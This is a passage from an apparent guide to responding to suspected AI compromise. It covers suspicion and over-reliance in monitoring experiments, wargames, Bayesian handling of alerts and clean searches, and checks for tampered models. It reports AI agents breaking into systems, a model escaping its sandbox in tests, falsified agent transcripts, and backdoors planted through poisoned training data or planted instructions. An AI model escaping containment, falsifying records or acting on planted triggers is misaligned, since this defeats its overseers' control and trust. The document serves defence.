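When the sentinel missed an attack, the officers still grew more suspicious. They looked for more information, took longer to respond and reached widely differing decisions. Of the 64 responses (two missions per officer), the researchers rated 11 (17.2%) as less desirable and counted 14 (21.9%) as over-reliance on the automated system. With so few responses, a few different choices would have shifted these percentages noticeably.

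Across the missions, greater suspicion went with worse performance, as measured by the quality and speed of decisions. Suspicion may not have been the cause, because an attack without a warning is harder to handle, and that difficulty could explain both the suspicion and the poor results.

It is also not entirely clear that suspicion slows officers down. Gay's doctoral dissertation on the same subject, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which, read literally, means that more suspicious officers responded faster. The two accounts would agree if a higher time score meant a quicker response. The result for missed attacks does not depend on how time was scored, because the 2019 paper states directly that officers took longer.

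Groups can lose time in another way. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of a Cabinet. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model with downloadable weights and few safeguards.

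The officials knew that criminals were behind the attacks, but they spent time debating, rather than responding to, what could have been either a national crisis or a routine operational problem. A company could do the same by arguing over whether an agent's odd file transfers are a safety or a security matter while the agent keeps running.

Three other difficulties may have slowed the officials. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical systems were, so they could not tell which to protect first. Officials also had no independent way to evaluate FlowGPT and had to rely on its developer's possibly biased account of the risks. The government had publicly backed and funded that developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure. Some of the hesitation may therefore have had more to do with political concerns than with doubt.

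The participants wanted escalation thresholds agreed in advance. That seems sensible, but no group had any for comparison, so the exercises can't show how much time the thresholds would save. Table-top exercises are also meant to make people talk, so they probably exaggerate how long officials would debate in a real emergency.

### Fixing on one culprit

In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, the participants' choice of response depended on whom they blamed. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs held in 2025, each with 11 to 14 participants. Of the 50 participants in total, 17 were current or former US government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. They played the president's senior security advisers and learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who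 was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

Before that revelation, players who considered China responsible saw an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, the United States would need China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. It could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. Wrongly blaming China would therefore have wasted time and antagonised the country whose help the right response required.

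Players therefore wanted a faster way to attribute attacks. They also looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. A team can take steps like these while it still disagrees about the culprit. But the term "no-regret" slightly overstates the case, because isolating a data centre can cut off people who depend on it, and the players themselves worried about the social and economic effects of emergency measures.

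The exercises show how much can depend on whom players blame, but they do not show that people choose a culprit too early. Notetakers recorded the discussions, RAND's analysts drew out the themes, and the team adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. No group knew the culprit from the start, so the players' decisions cannot be compared with those of an informed group. Smith and colleagues may give players a way to identify the culprit quickly in future runs, which would help to show whether better information leads to better choices.

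First suspicions have also been wrong in real incidents. The Week's *Blackouts* recounts a November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, a company that protects and routes traffic for many websites. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, suspected an attack, but the cause was an important file that had unexpectedly doubled in size and spread across the network, crashing the system. His suspicion was a reasonable first guess, and it would have become a fixation only if he had kept to it after the evidence pointed elsewhere. Hugging Face's initial list of suspects in July 2026 also omitted the real source.

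### Overreaction and giving up control

In all four RAND runs, players worried that more attacks would follow. They said this uncertainty would incline them to respond more aggressively and to take preventive measures that were themselves disruptive. These were stated intentions, from discussions that lasted a few hours at most. A larger study that experimentally varied the information players had produced a more complicated result.

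*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in conflict with an equally strong neighbour. The researchers randomly assigned teams to four conditions. Some teams learned from an intelligence report that the neighbour could probably disable their nuclear command system and that it was unclear how to fix the weakness. Others learned that they could probably disable the neighbour's system. A third group learned both, and a control group had neither the weakness nor the ability.

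Teams planned their response to a territorial crisis. Most teams then planned for a more serious crisis, in which the neighbour had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

| What the team believed | Put nuclear forces on alert in the milder crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the graver crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side's command system is vulnerable | 28% | 0% |
| Only its own system is vulnerable | 28% | 0% |
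| Both systems are vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| Only the neighbour's system is vulnerable | 41% | 21% |

In the game, doubt about a team's own system mostly encouraged restraint, although many scholars had predicted that a country afraid of losing control of its weapons would be tempted to use them early. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60% in the milder crisis and 48% in the graver one said that it encouraged nuclear restraint. One explained that the team held back because it thought its command system might be compromised. Confidence in a cyber weapon was more dangerous than doubt, since every team that used nuclear weapons had a means of disabling the neighbour's command system. Only 9% of teams in the graver crisis used nuclear weapons, or about ten teams at most, so the difference between 11% and 21% depends on a few decisions.

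Doubt restrained teams less when the stakes were higher. In the milder crisis, 45% of the teams that had only the cyber weapon used it, while teams that were also vulnerable used it about half as often. In the graver crisis, 92% of the vulnerable teams used it, compared with 82% of the teams that had only the weapon. One team reasoned that it had to assume its own system was compromised and should therefore attack the neighbour's system to buy time.

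Other teams tried to remove the doubt by delegating launch authority to lower-level commanders or proposing to automate the launch of nuclear weapons. One team authorised its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbour had attacked only the command system. These measures make it harder for an intruder to block a launch but also make a launch by mistake more likely. Schneider and colleagues found this reaction by reading the teams' plans, so it has less statistical support than the percentages for nuclear alert and use.

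An AI company could make a trade similar to the nuclear one. If managers feared losing access to their own controls, they might let software shut down services or revoke credentials without anyone's approval. Military officials are already considering how much to reduce people's role during an attack. Breaking Defense covered a US Army exercise with executives from 14 technology companies, in which an adversary's AI attacked faster than human defenders could respond. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, suggested that the appetite for risk might be different during such attacks than in peacetime.

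The restraint in the wargame may not carry over to companies. Players were strongly averse to nuclear weapons, and many wrote that they would do almost anything to avoid using them. A manager who can suspend an AI service for an hour has much less reason to hesitate. Cyberattacks may also be a special case. In The Record's *Wargames director Jackie Schneider*, Schneider says that players respond to them completely differently from physical attacks. Players also learned of the vulnerability from a clear intelligence report, whereas responders usually have to infer one from ambiguous signs. No opponent reacted to the players' plans, so the game measured what teams intended to do, not how a crisis would have unfolded.

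### Ignoring sound instruments

Once people find one untrustworthy component, they may stop trusting the others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes this "pull-down effect" in groups of drones, where one unreliable element lowers trust in the whole system. The same concern applies to investigations. For example, some transcripts of OpenAI's agents contained small falsified parts. A responder who threw out every transcript for that reason would lose much usable evidence, including records that other logs could confirm.

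The experiment with the unmanned vehicle showed little sign of this failure. An alert by itself did not make the officers more suspicious, and when the sentinel raised a false alarm, 61 of their 64 responses (95.3%) were highly desirable. The officers did much worse when the sentinel missed an attack, and some of their mistakes came from trusting it too much. Gay and colleagues point out that the military normally trains operators to trust their systems rather than suspect them. Staff who have worked with a monitoring tool for years may have the same habit and take the absence of alerts as proof that nothing is wrong.

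A false alarm is easier to dismiss when the operator can check it against another source. Responders investigating a compromised network may not have a second source they trust, so they may not handle false alarms as well as the officers did.

### When suspicion helped

Neither the operator experiment nor the wargame found that more suspicious people made better decisions overall. The closest thing to a benefit appeared in the wargame, where teams had reason to doubt that their command system would work. In most cases, this doubt made them more cautious about taking an irreversible action.

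Suspicion also prompted people to look further. Gay's dissertation concludes that alerts do not create suspicion on their own but can set off a wider search for information, which may then lead to suspicion. In the missions where the sentinel missed an attack, the officers' own suspicion was the only warning they had. If the less desirable responses and the cases of over-reliance do not overlap, about 61% of responses in those missions had neither problem. The experiment can't show how many responses would have been right if the officers had not become suspicious.

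Calhoun and colleagues planned a more direct test, an experiment on whether people who are more prone to suspicion are better at detecting phishing (fraudulent messages designed to steal information). The Air Force Academy, where the experiment was to take place, postponed it in favour of other priorities.

Existing results suggest that suspicion is most useful when it leads someone to check something specific that could settle the question. For example, an engineer who suspects that an intruder has changed an agent's instructions can compare them with a stored copy. If the engineer has only a vague sense that something is wrong, they have nothing specific to check and may keep searching while the agent runs.

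### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, a run of outages forced American officials to say publicly whether the failures were linked or hostile. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story, describes them. Microsoft's email and workplace services failed on 11 November. On 13 November, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase had trouble on 16 November, as did Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) the next day.

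TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) cites an analysis by researcher Rohit Krishnan, who found that the cluster of outages was probably the worst since August 2013. Americans sent nearly six million reports to Downdetector, a site that tracks outages, in the seven days to 16 November.

The outages had ordinary and mostly unrelated explanations. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix, JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The aviation agency's trouble involved overloaded old equipment. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that cybercriminals or other bad actors had caused them. Findlay Whitelaw of the security company Exabeam told TechRadar that such a cluster deserves attention, but that timing alone does not establish a common cause or a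 coordinated attack.

Separate failures can have a common cause other than an attacker. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), an earlier version of the Associated Press story, quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, on the NSA's outage. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and an alert in October had set off urgent patching. Clayton said some systems, including some at the NSA, had not come back up after the patches. The agency had mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", which is compatible with Clayton's account but sounds much less urgent.

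The patching explanation does not cover every case. Microsoft started deploying its faulty fix in the summer, before the PHP alert, and did not say what the fix was for. Senator Mark Warner nevertheless saw good reason to believe the disruptions were unintended consequences of efforts to make systems safer, though he left room to revise this judgement by prefacing it with "based on what we know today". The administration's "zero indication" statement may have been just as accurate, but the public could easily take it to mean officials had ruled out an attack.

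The public record of the officials' decisions consists mainly of statements, which give their conclusions but not how they reached them. Clayton explained the NSA outage on the day it happened. That explanation may well have been correct, but OpenAI's staff also had a plausible ordinary explanation on the first evening of their July outage.

The following week, a person familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that a cyberattack had breached an unclassified CIA system that handled intelligence from publicly available sources. It was not clear who was responsible. The breach did not contradict the earlier statements, which concerned outages at other organisations. But a security team that had spent the month attributing every failure to a bad patch would have been less likely to recognise such a breach.

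## Judging whether a compromise has happened

After a month of failures caused by bad patches, responders can reasonably expect the next failure to have the same cause. How far they can rely on that expectation depends on how often attacks cause such failures, and on whether the new evidence fits an attack much better than a bad patch. To work this out, they can list the rival explanations, give each a base rate (how often it proves true in comparable cases), estimate how probable each piece of evidence would be under each explanation, and update the base rates accordingly.

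Take the company whose agent sends files to an unknown address. Suppose the team starts from the base rates below and then learns that somebody used the agent's credential from an unfamiliar location minutes before the first transfer. The figures are invented.

| Explanation | Base rate | Probability of this evidence if the explanation is true | Base rate × probability | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
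| Fault | 60% | 2% | 1.2% | 18% |
| Model pursuing its task by unintended means | 25% | 2% | 0.5% | 7% |
| Outside intruder | 12% | 40% | 4.8% | 71% |
| Insider | 3% | 10% | 0.3% | 4% |

Each figure in the last column is a product divided by the sum of the products, 6.8%. Intrusion becomes the leading explanation even though an intruder would leave this trace less than half the time, because a fault would be 20 times less likely to leave it. The trace is equally probable under a fault and a model's workaround, so the team would need other evidence to distinguish them, and could check whether the address appears in the agent's configuration.

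Leaving an explanation off the list effectively gives it a base rate of zero, and no evidence can raise a probability from zero. Hugging Face's first public list of possible attackers did not include a laboratory testing its own model. Adding an entry for "something else", with a base rate of a few per cent, allows for omitted explanations, although nobody can estimate with much confidence how probable any evidence would be if one of them were true.

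### Bayes' rule and a single alert

When the question is only whether there is a compromise, the same calculation takes a shorter form, known as the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if there is a compromise, divided by its probability if there is none. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*).

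Suppose that on a given day one agent in 1,000 is compromised, so the odds are 1 to 999. A monitor raises an alert for 90% of compromised agents and 2% of uncompromised ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 90 / 2 = 45. After an alert, the odds that the agent is compromised are 45 to 999, a probability of 4.3%.

Among 100,000 such agents, 100 are compromised, and 90 of those trigger an alert. The other 99,900 are not compromised, but 2% of them, or 1,998, trigger one too. Only 90 of the 2,088 alerts, about 4%, are real. People who hear "90% detection" and conclude that an alert is 90% likely to be real have ignored the base rate of 1 in 1,000.

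Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits it and finds that it is still unclear in the field how low a false alarm rate has to be to count as "low". In the example, the rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09% for a single alert to make a compromise as likely as not.

Real monitoring produces far more noise than the example. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, covers 115 million network alerts from the security operations centre of a US supercomputing institute between 2018 and 2022. About one alert in 10,000 was connected to a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were "benign triggers", in which the alarm correctly detected something that had a legitimate explanation. The institute runs an unusually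 open network for researchers, so a company's figures could differ a good deal. But the 21 security practitioners interviewed for *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, also attributed most of their "false positives" to benign triggers.

A system may be compromised even when an explanation of this kind is correct. OpenAI's staff correctly traced their 27 June alert to a hacking test, but the agents in that test had already taken control of Artifactory.

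Even after an experienced analyst confirms an alert, it can still be more likely to be false than real. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security alerts, such analysts recognise about 85–90% of real incidents and correctly dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. An analyst's confirmation therefore has a likelihood ratio of roughly 3 to 4.5, which would raise the 4.3% probability to between 11% and 17%. A dismissal would lower it to below 1%. Both calculations assume that the analyst's mistakes are independent of the monitor's, which is doubtful if both work from the same records.

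### When two alerts count as one

Suppose a second monitor, as accurate as the first, also raises an alert about the agent. If it draws on separate evidence, such as the cloud provider's own traffic records, the team can multiply the odds by 45 again. The odds become 2,025 to 999, and the probability rises from 4.3% to 67%.

Now suppose that both monitors read the same log server, which is itself suspect. A wrong clock or an invented log entry that sets off the first monitor will also set off the second. The second alert's likelihood ratio is therefore how many times more probable that alert is with a compromise than without one, given that the first has already sounded. If the second monitor simply repeats the first, it will sound in either case, so the ratio is 1 and the probability of compromise stays at 4.3%.

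Most pairs of monitors are between fully independent and fully redundant. If the second monitor confirms 95% of the first's true alerts but repeats half of its false ones, its likelihood ratio is 1.9, and the probability of compromise rises only to 7.9%. A team that treated the two as independent would estimate 67%.

The number of alerts can mislead in the same way. In one attack that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, a compromised server set off 1,069 alerts of one kind by repeating the same action. The alerts showed only that one server kept doing one thing, and a misconfigured program repeating a harmless action could have set off just as many.

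Before combining alerts, responders need to trace each one back to the record it came from. Correlating faint signals revealed the intrusion at Hugging Face, and this method works best when the signals come from sources that would not all fail together. If the log server may have been altered, responders should consider, as a separate explanation, that someone is writing false records. This would explain any number of alerts from that server, and responders could test it by checking evidence of the same events from outside the server.

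### What a clean search is worth

Investigators often report that they found no evidence of tampering. The value of that report depends on how likely the search was to find tampering if there had been any.

Suppose a team puts the probability of a compromise at 30%, then searches with a method that would find 60% of compromises and never produces false findings. If there is a compromise, the search comes back clean 40% of the time. If there is none, it always does. A clean result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.4, which lowers the odds of a compromise from 30:70 to 12:70, so the probability is still 14.6%. With a method that would find 95% of compromises, the ratio is 0.05 and the probability drops to 2.1%.

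| Share of compromises the search would find | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Probability of a compromise, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 30% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 14.6% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 2.1% |

In the first row, a team searches logs from which an intruder could have erased every trace. Even if the search takes days and looks thorough, finding nothing doesn't make a compromise less likely.

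The few available measurements are closer to the 60% search than to the 95% one. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with the centre's network alerts, four were undetectable from those alerts. Searching the alerts would therefore have found at most 64% of the attacks, though this figure is imprecise because there were only 11 cases. In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that Uber built to detect attacks on its employees' AI agents. On a benchmark of 42 malicious and 260 harmless tasks, it caught 67% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. An alert from such a system is strong evidence of an attack, but a clean result would only lower the 30% probability of compromise to 12.5%.

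Uber's engineers could have made a clean result stronger evidence against compromise by removing the quick first check that decides which sessions get closer analysis. Without that check, detection rose to about 80%, and a clean result would have reduced the 30% probability of compromise to about 8%. Removing it also produced two false alarms, raised costs by 29% and slowed the system's answers. Li and colleagues preferred to avoid false alarms, which is sensible for everyday monitoring of more than 10,000 sessions a day. During an incident, when the team already suspects a particular agent, the more sensitive setting looks better.

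Repeating a search that found nothing adds little evidence if the second attempt would miss the same things. A method that misses different things is more useful. If two independent searches that each find 60% of compromises both found nothing, the probability of compromise would fall from 30% to 6.4%.

An organisation that says "we found no evidence of tampering" is reporting only the result of its search. To justify saying "we have verified that the system is clean", it must compare each relevant component with a reference it has good reason to trust, for example by checking a model file's digital fingerprint against one recorded at release. The result covers only the components compared, and it assumes that nobody altered the reference or the comparison tool. A matching fingerprint shows that the model has not changed since its release, but the model may already have been compromised by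 then.

A useful report of a clean search therefore includes which systems and dates the team covered, what kinds of compromise it could have missed, and how much of the investigation is complete. Yang and colleagues found that staff detected most successful attacks on the day they happened but took 53 days on average to investigate them, so a statement in the first week that there is "no evidence" is likely to come before most of the investigation has been done.

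### Where base rates come from

The 1 in 1,000 and the 30% above are assumptions, and a real team has little data to replace them with. An early figure comes from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Its 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 found that 95% did not involve an attacker (summarised in Brennen, 2026, *AI Incident Response Guidebook*). The figure is now mainly of historical interest, because hardly any of the systems covered could use software tools as today's agents do.

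*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a newer catalogue specific to agents, covers 199 incidents, 63 from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Of the 72 that occurred "in the wild", 62 (86%) had no attacker, and only two involved prompt injection. The most common causes were an agent acting on the wrong target and an agent using authority that nobody had checked.

Across the whole catalogue, however, attacks make up 109 of the 199 incidents, and planted or otherwise untrusted instructions are the most common cause, with 82. A company investigating its own agent should give more weight to the 72 cases in the wild, because the other 127 are mostly attacks and would greatly inflate its estimate of how likely an attack is. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while attacks rose only from 50 to 59. Two people labelled the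 causes after reading summaries. One of the researchers checked 30 of the labels and agreed with all of them, which shows that the labels are consistent but not that the original reports identified the causes correctly.

News coverage also shapes these figures. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset built from news reports, assigns 9% of its incidents to security weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them, and 20% to a lack of capability or robustness. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that two of the best-known public databases also draw on news articles, while developers keep their fuller records private and have little incentive to share them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) adds that databases define incidents differently, and that so much harm goes unreported that most counts are best treated as lower bounds. Under-reporting distorts the share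 of attacks unless it affects every kind of incident equally, and there is no reason to think it does. Companies may not disclose embarrassing faults, and they may never discover careful intruders.

The developers' own records may not soon show whether a compromise has happened. In September 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps. The report relies on unnamed sources. The total includes both real-world events and tests, some of them designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it counts failed attempts to get round safeguards as well as successful ones. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

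Converting such a total into a base rate requires the number of test runs, which Mills's sources put at hundreds of thousands, "or more". For example, 30,000 incidents would be 10% of 300,000 runs but 1% of three million. The number of incidents is also unsettled. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* quotes OpenAI as saying that it has to assess each case and expects its review to take months. Anthropic has published a rate for one behaviour, attempts by its Opus 5.5 model to escape a sandbox, which occurred in 1.5% of test runs. But the model could not complete its task in those tests without escaping, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use.

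An incident with no attacker can still involve a compromise. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no human attacker behind them, yet they compromised its systems thoroughly. The 95% and 86% figures are about attackers, so the share of incidents that involve a compromise could be considerably higher than the share that involve an attacker.

The other mistake is to count the same evidence twice. The 1 in 1,000 figure applies to agents on an ordinary day, while the 14% is the share of incidents in the wild that had an attacker. A team that starts from 14% has already taken the incident into account, so it should update only on further evidence and not multiply again by the likelihood ratio of the alert that revealed the incident.

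An organisation's own closed cases are often a better source than any public database for judging how likely an alert is to be true. At Uber, analysts judged 34% of the alerts they reviewed to be true, 17% to be true but not malicious (mostly the company's own security teams running tests) and 49% to be false. The 34% is not a rate of compromise, because the most common true alerts concerned credentials that had been exposed, generally by accident. These figures still give a responder at Uber a far better starting point than the benchmark would, because every alert on the benchmark was correct and attacks made up 14% of its tasks, a much higher share than in daily use.

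When the base rate is uncertain, a team can run the calculation with a low and a high value. For example, further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises a starting probability of 5% to 34%, and one of 14% to 62%. If the team would take the same action at 34% as at 62%, it does not need a better base rate. If it would act differently, the team knows that its decision depends on the base rate. The probability at which an action becomes worthwhile depends on the action's downsides and the harm that waiting could cause.

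### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have long taught a method that looks similar but leaves out the arithmetic. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite explanation and ignoring the rest. An analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. The analyst then removes items that fit every hypothesis equally well, adds up the inconsistencies, and treats the hypothesis with the fewest as the most likely. Finally, the analyst tests how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items, reports the conclusion, and names future signs that would change it. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer calls the procedure "surprisingly effective" and recommends it for controversial questions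 because it leaves an audit trail.

Adding up only the inconsistencies can produce odd results. Suppose four of five findings point strongly to an intruder and the fifth conflicts with that explanation. A fault that explains none of the four, but conflicts only mildly with the fifth, would score better than an intruder. ACH also does not account for base rates. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), who examined how analysts used the method in practice in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, note that it departs from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses are initially much more probable than others. This is normal in incident response, because compromises usually have a low base rate.

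Their evidence comes from an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just learned ACH and had to use it. The analysts read about a man from an invented region and estimated the probability that he belonged to each of four tribes, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. Those who used ACH were no more accurate than the others. They were also less consistent in their reasoning and less likely to use the tribes' sizes as base rates. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other.

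ACH did make analysts much better at recognising which facts were informative, but it did not make their final answers more accurate. The experiment was small, and all its facts were reliable, which the logs of a suspect network may not be. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used evidence of varying reliability, and ACH did not make people's probabilities more coherent there either.

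Two simple corrections worked better in the experiment with the British analysts. Replacing each analyst's four probabilities with the closest set that added up to 100% cut the average error by 35%. Doing this and also averaging the answers of all 50 analysts cut it by 61%, and most of the gain from averaging came with the first two or three people. An incident team could do this in a few minutes by having three members write down their probabilities separately before anyone speaks. The ACH table is still worth keeping as a record of what the team considered, provided it has a row for base rates and supporting evidence counts too.

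### When to declare an incident

At some point a team has to decide whether an odd event is an incident that justifies calling in more people. OWASP's guide lists seven things to consider first:

- which AI system is affected, and how critical it is
- whether its function has been disrupted, degraded or manipulated
- whether the event is an attack or a malfunction
- whether data has been altered or exposed
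- how far the effects reach into other systems and operations
- what physical, financial, legal or other harm could follow
- what it means for suppliers, customers and regulators

Only the third item concerns the cause. The other six concern consequences, which a team can often estimate while the cause is still unknown. If a team thought it had to answer every item before declaring, the third could delay it for weeks, since Brennen warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take that long. It makes more sense to record a probability for each explanation and base the decision on the other six items. The list sets no threshold for any of them, so each organisation has to choose its own.

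To help with the third item, the guide lists signs of compromise for each layer of an AI system, from the model to the machines it runs on. It separates signs of an "AI compromise", such as poisoned training data, from signs of an ordinary cyber compromise, such as the unauthorised use of a key. Some signs, such as a model file whose fingerprint doesn't match the original, appear under both headings. That mismatch is good evidence that the file has changed, but it hardly helps to distinguish between the two kinds of compromise. Other signs, such as a sudden drop in accuracy, also occur when the data a model receives has drifted from its training data. The guide does not include how often each sign appears without a compromise, which a responder would need to know to calculate a likelihood ratio.

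Once a team has declared an incident, it scores the impact from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions, and the highest score sets the overall severity. An incident that scores 2 for its effect on the system's function but 4 for its effect on data is critical. If the scores were averaged, low scores on other dimensions could hide a serious data leak. But the calculation doesn't include how sure the team is, so a confirmed leak and a 15% chance of the same leak could receive the same score. Writing the probability next to the score would let readers tell them apart.

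## Checking whether a model has been altered

A responder can check in minutes whether a model file's fingerprint matches the original. Few other signs on OWASP's list can be checked that quickly. Most other checks on a model take hours or weeks and give less certain answers. A careless check can also destroy evidence. For example, restarting an agent to see whether it misbehaves again may erase the text it was working from the first time.

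### Collecting evidence before testing

The chips' working memory and the agent's context are usually gone by the time anyone notices a problem, so collection often starts with the next items in the order that Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose: the host computer's memory, the server's logs, the retrieval store, and the records of the agent's actions and memory. The company whose agent sends files to an unknown address would therefore export its logs and copy its document store before changing any settings, and collect the weights and training data later.

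Each copy needs a timestamp and a hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents that identifies them. With these, the team can later show that nobody changed the copy. A copy of the document store shows only what the store contained when the team copied it. If someone planted a document on Monday and deleted it on Wednesday, a copy from Thursday won't include it.

The next steps depend on the team's access to the model. A developer can compare the weights with an earlier version, inspect the model's internal activity and trace behaviour to particular training examples, although these methods are approximate in large models. An organisation that runs another company's model has only its own records to work from. A regulator who sees only inputs and outputs should keep dated transcripts and ask for the provider's records early.

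If the provider has updated the model since the incident, an outsider who finds nothing wrong may have tested a different model from the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing safeguard "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that links a behaviour to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. The EU's AI Act points towards such a record but doesn't define one.

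Many of the checks need something trustworthy to compare the suspect model with. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) lists the traces that each stage of an AI system's life can leave. Several could serve this purpose: checkpoints saved during training, the base model that a developer adapted, backups, version histories and old test results. Access logs on storage servers can show who could have changed them. Staeves and colleagues deliberately left the stages unordered so that an investigator who suspects tampering at one stage still looks for traces from the others.

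### Fingerprints, signatures and attestation

Changing a single number in a model's weights changes the file's hash. A mismatch with the hash the developer recorded at release could come from tampering, a routine update or conversion to a more compact format.

An intruder who can replace the weights may also be able to replace a list of hashes on the same server. A digital signature makes this harder. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that somebody with the secret key approved the file, but that person may not have been authorised to use it. An old model with a known flaw will also still carry a valid signature.

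Hashes and signatures describe a stored file, but the machine may be running something else. With hardware attestation, a protected chip measures the software that the machine loads and signs the result, which someone elsewhere can compare with the expected value. This shows what the machine loaded if the chip is trustworthy and the measurement includes the weights. It doesn't show what instructions the agent received afterwards.

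None of these checks can detect a change made before the model was signed. Suppose an engineer slips harmful examples into the training data in March, and the developer finishes and signs the model in April. In July the hash will match, the signature will be valid and the attestation will succeed. These results still narrow the search, because they mean that any tampering with the weights happened before the developer signed the model.

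Code that comes with a model needs a separate check. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with weights from malicious code that is hidden in model files and can run as soon as someone loads the model. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against such code. A responder should scan a suspect model before loading it onto a clean test machine, or the code could infect that machine.

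### Instructions, memory and training data

Matching weights don't rule out compromise elsewhere in the system. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that attackers can also compromise an agent through its prompt, its retrieval store or its record of past experience, so a hidden trigger may lie outside the weights.

Standing instructions are the easiest to check, because a responder can compare the current text with a stored copy. Memory and retrieved documents have no single correct version. A team can compare them with a snapshot from before the incident, but it then has to judge each addition, and most will be legitimate. Removing a suspicious document and repeating the task helps to show whether the document matters, if the team does this enough times to allow for variation in the model's answers. In a system with several agents, the team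 also needs to read their records together, because an attacker can split a hidden instruction among the agents.

Training data is much harder to check. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute investigated how much training data an attacker would have to control. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

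For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, there were roughly 155 million of them. An auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1.6% chance of coming across at least one of the 250, and would have to read about 1.9 million for a 95% chance. Software can scan all the documents, but the auditor has to know what to search for.

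Souly and colleagues tested a simple behaviour that anyone would notice once it appeared. They did not show that 250 documents could give a model a complicated hidden goal, and their models were small by current standards. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

Data from the later stages of training is more promising to search because the datasets are much smaller. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties, also notes that the poisoned examples in them contain the trigger in plain text. However, Souly and colleagues again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, and *SilentCall* (2026) found the same for agents that use software tools. *SilentCall* also found that when poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, the model misbehaved even without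 the trigger, which ordinary tests could reveal.

### Comparing behaviour with a trusted version

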